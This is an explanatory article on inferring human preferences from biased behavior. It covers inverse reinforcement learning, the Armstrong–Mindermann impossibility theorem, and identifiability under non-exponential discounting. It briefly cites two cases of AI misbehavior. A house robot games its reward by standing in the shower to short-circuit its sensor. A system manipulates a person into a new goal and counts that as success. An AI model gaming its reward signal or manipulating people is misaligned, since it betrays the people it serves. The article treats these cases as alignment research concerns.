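# Inferring what people want from behavior shaped by impulses, habits and biases

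## What it means to infer preferences from imperfect behavior

Preference inference means trying to work out what someone wants from what they do. Economists use purchases, psychologists use choices in the laboratory, and computer scientists use clicks and driving logs. The task would be fairly easy if people always acted in the way that best served their goals. But people often give in to temptation, repeat old routines and act on mistaken beliefs, and an observer who ignores this can wrongly conclude that they wanted what they did.

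A woman sets out to eat at a vegetarian cafe, but she passes a donut shop on the way and eats a donut there instead. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a computer model built around this walk. An observer who knows the map and her route, but not her intentions, could explain the stop in several ways. She may prefer donuts, or she may prefer the cafe but have given in to temptation at the shop window or wrongly believed that the cafe had closed. In the paper's version, another branch of the donut shop is slightly closer to her starting point, so someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone there. Her route was therefore inefficient whichever food she preferred, and the observer has to assume she made some kind of mistake before inferring any preference.

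In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed what became the theory of revealed preference, under which a shopper who takes A when she could equally have had B has shown that she prefers A. This was practical because economists could record purchases but had no direct way to measure satisfaction. The theory requires consistency, so a person who picks A over B today should not pick B over A tomorrow from the same options. But it gives no weight to people's plans. If a woman plans to skip a donut and then eats it, the theorist concludes that she preferred to eat it. If she walks past the shop the next day without buying one, the theorist must either call her inconsistent or decide that the two days offered different options.

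### From rewards to actions and back

Computer scientists work on the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects a lot of it. IRL infers the reward from the behavior. Steinhardt and Evans describe the problem in five parts. States are the situations the agent can be in, such as the corner where the woman is standing. Actions are what she can do, here the directions she can walk, and a rule determines which state each action leads to. Her policy is what she does in each state, possibly with some randomness. Her reward function gives each state or action a number for how much she values it. The observer knows the map, sees samples of the policy, and tries to infer the reward function.

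Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat this as a problem in Bayesian statistics. The observer starts with a prior belief about which reward functions are likely, then gives more weight to those that make the observed actions probable. The second step requires a behavioral model, also called the planner, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward function would act, including what mistakes she would make. The simplest model assumes perfect optimality, but then a single mistake would permanently rule out the correct reward function.

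Most researchers therefore let the agent make random mistakes. *Boltzmann rationality*, which *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) describes as the most common model of this kind, makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action now and acts well afterwards. β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, her chance of error approaches zero. ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the sum over all available actions makes the probabilities add up to one.

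When the only two actions are eating a donut and going to the cafe, the formula implies that the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities equals β × (Q(donut) − Q(cafe)). If she eats donuts on eight days out of ten, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.39. With β = 1, the donut is therefore worth about 1.39 units more to her than the cafe, but with β = 2 the difference is only about 0.69. The frequencies determine only the product of β and the difference in value, so an observer who doesn't know how error-prone she is can tell which option she prefers but not how strongly.

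The formula has a respectable justification. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a derivation in which the agent begins indifferent among its actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good. Boltzmann choice is then the best the agent can do, and β measures how much effort it can put in. The inference works when people's errors are of this kind. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis inferred the preferences of suboptimal simulated agents well enough to compute policies that served those preferences better than the agents' own behavior had.

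The problem is errors that consistently favor the same option. Under the formula, the better option always has a better-than-even chance, so whatever the woman picks more than half the time must be worth more to her. If she prefers the cafe but gives in at the shop window on eight days out of ten, the observer will conclude that she prefers donuts. More data make things worse. After ten such days, the best-fitting account on which donuts are worth more beats the best-fitting account on which they are not by about 7 to 1. After a hundred days at the same rate, the odds exceed 200 million to 1. Random mistakes cancel out over time, but the formula can account for one-sided mistakes only by attributing them to the reward function.

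Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a procrastinator who has nine days to write a paper, relaxes for eight and writes it on the last. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to her behavior using two models. The first assumed that she acted optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she wrote it, the estimate of how much she cared only returned to about its starting point, because the model could explain the whole sequence only as very noisy behavior. The second model allowed for the possibility that she overweights the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

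A mismatch between the assumed behavioral model and the real process is called misspecification. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate say the usual models are optimality, Boltzmann rationality and a related model called causal entropy maximisation. They argue that the real relationship between human preferences and human behavior is much more complex than any of these.

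### Four ways for a choice to go wrong

**Time inconsistency** means preferring one option in advance and another when the moment comes, with no new information in between. It depends on how people discount, that is, how much less a reward is worth to them for being d days away. The two standard formulas are:

- exponential: value now = reward × δ^d, with δ between 0 and 1
- hyperbolic: value now = reward / (1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting

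Suppose someone can have $100 on one date or $110 a day later. An exponential discounter compares 100 with 110 × δ, so she makes the same choice whether the first date is today or next month. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values $100 today at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so she takes the $100. If both dates are moved back thirty days, the values become 100/31, about 3.23, and 110/32, about 3.44, so she prefers to wait for the $110. But when the thirtieth day arrives, she will prefer the $100 again.

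Her route depends on whether she foresees this reversal. A *naive* agent plans as if her later self will share her present ranking, so she takes the short route past the donut shop, expecting to reach the cafe. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the reversal and takes a longer road to avoid the shop. An observer who assumes ordinary rationality will wrongly conclude that the first likes donuts and the second likes long walks.

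**Cue reactivity** is a surge of motivation set off by a sight, a smell or a vivid thought of the reward. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one marshmallow at once or two after a few minutes' wait. Waiting was much harder when they could see a marshmallow. Discount formulas include a reward's size and delay, but not whether it is visible. In practice, cue reactivity and hyperbolic discounting are easy to confuse, because rewards that are close in time also tend to be in view. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes flight attendants who smoke but typically feel no craving on a long flight until near the end. The paper attributes this to the cabin, a setting that predicts no cigarettes until landing is near. But a hyperbolic discounter's desire would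 also climb as the landing approached.

A **habit** is a learned response that its situation triggers. It doesn't require a surge of motivation, and it persists even when the outcome has lost its value. Psychologists call an action goal-directed, by contrast, if it depends on the current value of its outcome and on the belief that the action will produce that outcome. Robinson and Berridge retell an anecdote from the psychologist Guthrie, who had just finished an apple and was explaining to a visitor that it was a splendid way to avoid a smoke when the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Finishing food had become a trigger for lighting up, and he did it while his attention was elsewhere.

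Robinson and Berridge object to defining habit as behavior that persists after its outcome loses value. Such persistence shows that the behavior is insensitive to the outcome's current value, but a strong cue-triggered urge could persist in the same way. Habit also doesn't explain how a person raises money, finds a dealer and negotiates a purchase under difficult circumstances, since each step takes fresh planning.

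**Systematic errors of belief or judgment** make people pursue their goals badly without changing the goals themselves. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she enjoys the walk. They also describe a man who keeps forgetting his passwords, so his keystrokes make resetting them look like his goal. Experts make systematic errors too. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. They add that a radiologist who has just read several clear X-rays may feel that a positive one is due. An algorithm that learns from these diagnoses will learn to reproduce the errors caused by tiredness and this false expectation, along with the radiologists' expertise.

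One lunch at the donut shop fits all four mechanisms, but changing the circumstances could distinguish them. Having the woman order the night before would help if the cause were time inconsistency, covering the shop window would help if it were the cue, and giving her the correct opening hours would help if it were a false belief. If it were habit, she might go in even on a day when the donuts were stale. A passive record of where she ate includes such changes only by luck.

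### Wanting, "wanting" and liking

In everyday speech, "want" refers to several things that psychologists have reason to distinguish. A *cognitive desire* is wanting in the ordinary sense, in which a person represents an outcome, believes that certain actions lead to it, and plans accordingly. *Incentive salience*, or "wanting" in quotation marks, is a motivational pull that makes a reward and its cues attractive and attention-grabbing, often in brief peaks when a cue appears. *Liking* is the pleasure of the reward once it comes. The three usually occur together, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits "wanting" with giving cognitive desires much of their force. But they can also occur separately. Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, report that the brain circuitry behind "wanting" is distinct from the circuitry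 behind liking, and a person with an addiction can feel an intense urge for a drug that she no longer much enjoys and sincerely desires to quit. So the woman at the window may have a cognitive desire for the cafe and a "want" for the donut, and which of the two meals she would like more is a separate question.

An observer who calls the cafe her true preference and the donut a corruption of it is making a choice that no measurement requires. It may well be the right choice, particularly if she regrets the donut afterwards. But people also make mistakes when they plan, by being too strict or misjudging what they will enjoy. Kleinberg et al. note that in familiar settings automatic responses are sometimes substantially better than deliberate ones. In their example of a weakness for Doritos, the person decides to keep a few small bags in the house, since "a life without Doritos is no life at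 all". It would be odd to call his snacking pure error when he has planned for it.

What counts as an error can also depend heavily on the observer's theory. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) observes that many biases could be optimal in some range of environments once a theorist accounts for the effort that thinking takes. A rule about which behavior counts as a mistake is a *normative assumption* that the observer brings to the data, and two careful observers could make different ones.

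### Predicting a choice and identifying a preference

Eight donuts in ten days is a decent basis for predicting where the woman will eat tomorrow, whatever the cause, but the cause matters once somebody acts on her behalf.

Kleinberg et al. imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks the kitchen to match. It keeps him supplied with milk, but it also replaces the small bags of Doritos with large ones, then adds more large ones, and he ends up eating far more of them than he wants to. The pantry predicts his behavior accurately, because he does eat what is in front of him, but its makers had promised to learn his preferences. Kleinberg et al. call tasks like this *inversion problems*, because the goal concerns a mental state that the data do not measure and that must be inferred from behavior. They compare these problems to sonar. A submarine commander receives only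 the times at which echoes return and, however many there are, needs a physical model of how sound travels in water to convert them to distances.

A model can predict behavior more accurately than another and still be more wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99% of the time. A model that identifies her goal but makes small errors about how she pursues it could easily score lower. Steinhardt and Evans agree it is reasonable to object that the details of how she works would reveal her goal, so the better model would score higher. But they point out that in language modeling, systems that ignored grammatical structure long predicted text better than systems built around it.

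An analyst can test a forecast by holding back part of the record and counting the correct predictions. The analyst can't test inferred preferences this way, because nobody has recorded the preferences themselves. An observer of the donut shop has no equivalent of the seabed of known depth that a sonar engineer can use to check the physics. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether the blow is evidence of his values depends on what went on in his mind beforehand. An IRL algorithm observes only his movements, so it cannot learn the mental process that links reward to action.

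## Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from irrationality

Suppose the observer had far more data than ten days of lunches. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, including ones that will never occur, and a computer with unlimited power to study it. His *easy goal inference problem* is to use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open, despite its name.

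Even a complete table of what a person would do in every situation doesn't show which of her actions are mistakes. A machine can match her behavior by copying the table, but to serve her better than she serves herself, it must know which actions to imitate and which to correct. Christiano writes that the model of her errors "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair", and he doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behavior.

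His argument is informal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a similar result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function R and her planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. The proof assumes that the observer knows π perfectly, so more data could not help.

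The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then, in particular, p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. The planner in it describes a very odd person, whose behavior has nothing to do with what she values, but nothing in her behavior rules her out. The same gap appears in the Bayesian version of the problem, where the observer needs the probability of the behavior given each reward function:

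P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

P(p) is the probability the observer assigns to each planner before seeing any behavior. The sum can't be computed without it, and the behavior doesn't supply it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a separate problem, the ambiguity that remains even when the observer already knows the planner. Watching a person in enough different environments removes most of that ambiguity if she always acts optimally, but it may not help at all if the observer doesn't know how she is irrational.

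A woman buys a donut every day as she passes the shop window, but she would walk on to the vegetarian cafe if someone covered the window. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs for any policy, which reproduce the behavior but add nothing useful to it. The table applies these pairs to her. It also includes a more familiar account, in which she wants to eat healthily but gives in to impulse, and the reverse of that account.

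| Account of her | Planner | Reward | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows her actual routine, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | A donut if the window is open, a cafe meal if it is covered |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | A cafe meal if the window is open, a donut if it is covered |
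| Impulsive but health-seeking | Takes a donut if she can see one, otherwise picks the highest reward | 1 for the cafe, 0 for a donut | Always a cafe meal |
| Impulsive, reversed | Takes a donut if she can see one, otherwise picks the lowest reward | −1 for the cafe, 0 for a donut | Always a donut |

All five accounts predict the same purchases on every day, with the window open or covered, but they give a helper five different instructions.

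Covering the window can't show on its own that the sight of the donuts is to blame. On the greedy account, she wants donuts on days when the window is uncovered and cafe meals on days when it is covered. An observer can rule this out only by assuming that a curtain makes no difference to how much she values a lunch. Almost anyone would grant this assumption, but it is normative, and her purchases don't establish it.

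### How badly a helper could do

Armstrong and Mindermann rule out a cautious policy that would let a helper do tolerably well whatever the woman wants. They draw on a result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies machines that cannot trust their own reward signal. In one of its examples, a house robot gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The robot might suspect a fault and bake cakes instead. But if every kind of fault is possible, the reading for cakes may be the false one and the shower may really be good. A helper who knows nothing about the woman's planner is in the same position, since her behavior could be an arbitrarily distorted signal of her reward.

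Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best possible policy. They prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

The proof matches each reward function with its opposite. Suppose a service delivers one lunch a day for ten days, and the woman values either donuts at 1 and cafe meals at 0 or the other way round. If the service brings k donuts, its regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, which is half the worst possible regret. In general, let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under one reward function, and let G be what the chosen policy earns under it. The policy's regret is M − G under that function and G − m under the opposite one. These add up to M − m, the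 largest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

This is a worst-case result. A service with good reason to think she prefers cafe meals can do much better on average by bringing them. The proof does not show where that reason would come from. Everitt and colleagues say their theorem is unsurprising, because allowing every possible fault removes any connection between the signal and the truth. Their positive results all depend on limiting the faults, for example by assuming that the sensor is reliable in certain places and corrupt in only a limited number of others.

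### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often face this kind of problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists prefer a simple one, following Occam's razor. The hypothesis that a person hates everything she does looks like the sort of contrived explanation that Occam's razor should rule out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Take any compatible pair (p, R). A program that produces the pair needs only a short addition to run p on R and produce the policy π. Another short addition turns π into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent one, it wraps π in a planner that ignores its input and attaches a reward of zero. For the greedy one, it defines a reward of 1 for whatever π does and attaches the instruction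 "pick the highest". If these additions never cost more than c bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

The inequality holds for every compatible pair, including the shortest, so each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the correct planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of symbols to write. The proof therefore applies to "reasonable" languages, defined by Armstrong and Mindermann as those in which the additions above and the operation that reverses signs take at most some small number of bits. Ordinary languages appear to qualify, since picking the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison. But what makes a language reasonable in general is an open question, and the definition leaves the choice of c to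 intuition.

A second proof concerns the reversed account in the table. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that maps a reward function R to the policy p produces for −R. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. Reversing a pair adds at most a few bits to its description, and reversing it again restores the original, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) have nearly the same complexity. Of the mistakes in the table, this is the worst to act on, because the best policy for −R is the worst for R.

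Explanations within c bits of each other in length can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, so a pair ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less likely. The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but not that any of them is the shortest. For the reversed pair, they also don't show which of the two versions is shorter. A programmer can write a planner that minimizes costs as easily as one that maximizes rewards.

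Changing the measure of simplicity helps little. Penalizing slow programs would do little to exclude the indifferent planner, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch an argument that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs can be nearly as fast, provided the planner can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then use the indifferent pair for some situations and the greedy pair for the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

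### The part that remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would endorse, which gives a sensible account of the woman's goals and lapses, is well above the minimum complexity. If so, a learner that prefers simpler pairs would favor the degenerate ones. Their argument for the conjecture is only qualitative, because defining the sensible pair precisely would probably already solve the problem.

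They argue first that a sensible pair has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. Besides including this *anchoring bias*, the pair must account for why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and by how much. They then point out that people judge rationality differently. One study they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would therefore include information about whoever was judging, which the behavior doesn't contain. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that extracts goals from behavior.

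In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments don't establish the conjecture. A sensible pair may well be complex, but so is human behavior, and what matters is whether a shorter program generates the same behavior. If the woman's actions do come from a goal and a set of biases, describing those could be the shortest way to describe what she does. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write one would be to write the sensible pair and then convert it.

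Kokotajlo also argued that the same reasoning would make Occam's razor useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. They could instead propose an empty initial state and a law under which exactly the observed events happen. This degenerate theory is also only slightly longer than the shortest one.

He is right about the conjecture. A pair can contain more information than the behavior without being longer than the shortest program for the behavior, and a long history of failure is weak evidence about the length of a program that nobody has found. The comparison with physics is less convincing. The degenerate law predicts the same events as the proper one, so it does no harm when the aim is prediction. Kokotajlo answered that scientists also ask what would have happened otherwise, such as whether posting nuclear launch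 codes on the internet would have led to a launch, and for that they need the proper split. But physicists can watch the same laws act on many different starting conditions, whereas nobody can give the woman a new reward function and watch the same planner work on it. Paying her to skip the donut comes closest, but then the observer has to infer how much she values the money.

His reply also fails to refute the proofs. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, its reversal would be only a few bits longer, and the purchases would not show that the shortest pair was the right one. Kokotajlo himself suspected that Occam's razor would be insufficient. His example was someone who gives little to the poor, and does so conspicuously and ineffectively. She may care about the poor and have several complicated failings, or she may only want to look as if she cares. Some people would accept the second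 account because it is simpler, but others would say that a person can have many failings and still really care about the poor.

### Looking inside the head

The proofs assume that the observer sees only behavior. Two people with the same policy could still have different things going on in their brains, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example. Alice has a full house, and the only hand that beats hers is four tens. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the four tens. Her call is the same in both cases, although the two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

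We could learn what she wants from her algorithm. In one version, a routine estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and she calls if the estimate is above one half. In the other, a routine estimates it from Bob's behavior, and she calls if the estimate is below one half. This method works only if the quantity labeled "chance of winning" really represents that chance. Brains don't have the labels a programmer gives variables, so a neuroscientist has to work out what each part represents.

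Armstrong takes this further in *Learning human preferences*, which separates knowing an agent's behavior, knowing its internal algorithm and knowing what the parts of the algorithm mean. He thinks simplicity is a good guide for inferring the algorithm from behavior, but a poor one for inferring what its parts mean. In a diagram of an agent with components for beliefs, preferences and action selection, someone could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the arrows. They could also draw the action selector so large that it includes nearly everything else, which brings back the indifferent planner. A commenter on the post raises the more basic worry that preferences may be something observers calculate from many parts of the system, rather than a component of it.

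Brain evidence can still rule out many accounts. If the woman's brain represents the cafe while she plans her route, and a separate circuit becomes active when she sees the donuts, the indifferent account is hard to take seriously. Berridge and Robinson provide evidence of this kind with their finding that "wanting" and liking depend on distinct circuitry. But such evidence doesn't determine which circuit should guide a helper. Armstrong suggests adding assumptions about what preferences are like, for example that they change more slowly than beliefs. That assumption would probably favor the cafe over a brief urge at the window, because of how the observer had chosen to define a preference.

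### Assumptions that people share

People manage this inference every day. A friend who sees the woman walk to a closed cafe assumes that she didn't know it was closed, and most other people would assume the same. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. As Rohin Shah writes when introducing Armstrong's summary of the result, the biases and the reward can't be learned together from data "without more assumptions."

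In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He proposes extracting the assumptions people already use, without first justifying them from philosophical principles. This is the most promising reply to the theorem, but it is in some tension with the argument for the conjecture, which relied on people *disagreeing* about what is rational. Both can be true if people usually agree in easy cases, such as the closed cafe, and disagree in harder ones, such as the donut, which one friend may see as a lapse and another as a treat. Even where people agree, the assumption they share could be wrong.

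Shared ways of describing a product don't help much either. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* considers people bidding for chocolate that the seller describes as "sweet". Someone who bids $5 may value the chocolate at $5, or she may value it at $4 and add a dollar because the word appeals to her. The word may also make her enjoy the chocolate more, like a placebo, in which case the extra dollar isn't a mistake.

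Choosing the wrong account of a person's behavior is especially risky when a system can change the behavior it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a system that can either leave a person alone or manipulate her into perfectly pursuing some new goal. If the system assumes that she is always rational, it will treat her new behavior as evidence of a new desire and count the manipulation as a success. Another observer could say that her desires are unchanged and she now acts against them. Even a system that assigns a very low probability to her being rational may manipulate her, if the new goal is easy enough to satisfy and pursuing it does little harm by the standard of her old one.

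What an observer can infer about someone's preferences depends on what the observer assumes about her behavior. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best fixed strategy disappears over time, the observer can generally infer her preferred action in each situation and nothing else about her preferences. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the paper bounds the error in the whole inferred reward function, and the bound depends on how often she visits each situation. But the paper notes that perfect Boltzmann behavior requires her to know the exact value of every action, which real people don't.

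De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so an observer can infer values from other values as well as from behavior. This could help with the many things people care about but rarely get to act on. The assumption also gives the observer a reason to reject the greedy account of the woman at the donut shop, which lists a separate, unconnected reward for each thing she does. But that reason comes from a theory of human values, and her purchases still fit the greedy account just as well.

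The assumptions are easy to accept in narrow enough settings. Christiano thinks a simple model of human error works for driving from one place to another, because people do this roughly rationally and it is fairly clear what counts as a mistake. He doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company.

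## How much a known or mistaken model of the chooser leaves open

Even if the observer knows exactly how the woman turns her preferences into actions, including how often and in what way she errs, unlimited data can leave several reward functions possible. Researchers call this *partial identifiability*. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes the remaining ambiguity as a set of transformations. A behavioral model determines the reward *up to* that set if two reward functions produce the same behavior exactly when a transformation in the set turns one into the other. If the only such transformation were adding a constant, the observer could learn everything about the reward except the constant.

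### Potential shaping

The most important of these transformations is *potential shaping*. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the exponential discount factor, written δ in the earlier formula. The agent gains the discounted potential of each state when she arrives and loses it when she leaves. Over a whole journey, these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which is the same for all her options.

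Say the woman has γ = 0.9 and is standing at the corner by the donut shop. She can eat a donut there or walk on to the cafe door, where she can eat or go home. The table gives the cafe door a potential of 10 and every other state 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eat a donut at the corner | 6 | 6 |
| Walk on to the cafe door | 0 | 9 |
| Eat at the cafe | 10 | 0 |
| Go home from the cafe door | 0 | −10 |

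With the original rewards, walking on and eating at the cafe is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. With the shaped rewards, it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. At the door, eating is worth 10 more than going home in both columns. A Boltzmann-rational woman would therefore behave the same way under either set of rewards, even though the original rewards describe someone who wants the meal and the shaped rewards describe someone who enjoys the walk, gets nothing from the meal and hates turning back.

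For many purposes this doesn't matter. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates two earlier results that explain why. First, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, or *redistribution*, which changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but not the action's expected reward. Second, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that Boltzmann-rational behavior with a known β leaves only shaping and redistribution open. An observer with the correct model can therefore learn a reward function that ranks every policy as the woman's own does, which is enough for a helper who acts in the same environment and discounts the future as she does.

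*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives an even simpler version. It uses the maximum-entropy model, in which the agent gets a bonus for keeping her choices random, so her choices again follow an exponential formula. If the observer uses the logarithm of each action's observed probability as the reward, the observer gets the correct difference in value between any two policies. This resembles the greedy account from the impossibility proof, in which she values whatever she does. It works here because the observer has already assumed that she does things more often when they are better for her.

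The ambiguity can lead to the wrong choice once the discount factor changes. With γ = 0.5, the original rewards make the cafe worth 5, so the donut is better, but the shaped rewards still make the cafe worth 9. A change in the environment can do the same, because redistribution can assign any reward to a transition that never happens, such as crossing a footbridge that is closed today. Skalse and Abate (2023) conclude that none of the standard models of the chooser guarantees the right optimal policy under new dynamics or a new discount factor, even when the model is correct. A new starting point does not cause this problem.

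### Watching under more than one condition

The two columns of the table differ at γ = 0.5, so an observer could distinguish them by watching someone with the same tastes and that discount factor. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally that a maximum-entropy agent's demonstrations under two distinct discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine its reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition on the rank of a matrix that is easy to check and holds exactly when a given collection of experts is varied enough for this.

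*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can impose any dynamics on the environment needs only a small (logarithmic) number of experiments to recover as much of the reward as is theoretically possible. If the observer has to choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

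But the learner needs the true discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried to infer them along with the reward. In its full experiments, only the true discount factors allowed any reward function to reproduce the experts' behavior. With just two experts in a toy domain, however, every pair of discount factors had a reward function that fit the behavior, and about 40% of those reward functions generalized poorly to new tasks.

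With people, an experimenter can't set the discount factor, and two people who differ in patience may also differ in taste. Changing the environment is more practical, but as with the covered shop window, the experimenter must still assume that the person's reward function stays the same throughout.

### The gym membership

All of this assumes exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate use a gym example to show what changes without it. A person can buy a membership or go home. If she buys one, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she later enjoys the benefits. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. She discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

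At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

What she does depends on how she handles the reversal. A resolute agent sticks to the ranking she had at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises. A naive agent buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated agent realizes that she wouldn't use a membership, so she goes home without buying one. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, so under it all three would act alike.

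### What her behavior leaves open

Skalse and Abate model these agents' behavior by putting each agent's valuation of her options into the Boltzmann formula. They assume that the observer knows the environment's dynamics, the discount function and β. Their environments are *episodic*, meaning every path ends within a fixed number of steps. Without such a limit, hyperbolically discounted values could be infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound.

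For sophisticated and naive agents, Theorems 6 and 7 show that two reward functions produce the same behavior exactly when, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the agent's valuation of every action there by the same amount. This is potential shaping again, but applied to the valuations of a sophisticated or naive agent. The paper has no matching theorem for resolute agents, whose choice in a state can depend on when they reach it. Offered 2 now or 3 one step later, a resolute agent who starts there compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If she arrives after two steps, she compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3.

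In the gym example, it's easy to find rival reward functions that an observer could not rule out:

| Reward function | Buy | Exercise | Enjoy | Best plan if γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual one | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise (8.9) |
| A rival, if she is naive | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy, then go home (1) |
| A rival, if she is sophisticated | −1 | −1 | 0 | Go home at once (0) |

The naive agent's actual rewards make buying a membership worth 1 more than going home at the start, and exercising worth 1 less than going home afterwards. The rival rewards give the same two differences, so she would behave identically under them at every β. But a helper who wants to plan for her without reversals has to replace her hyperbolic discounting with exponential discounting, which is consistent over time. At γ = 0.9, the best plan under her actual rewards is to exercise, while the best plan under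 the rival rewards is to buy a membership and never use it.

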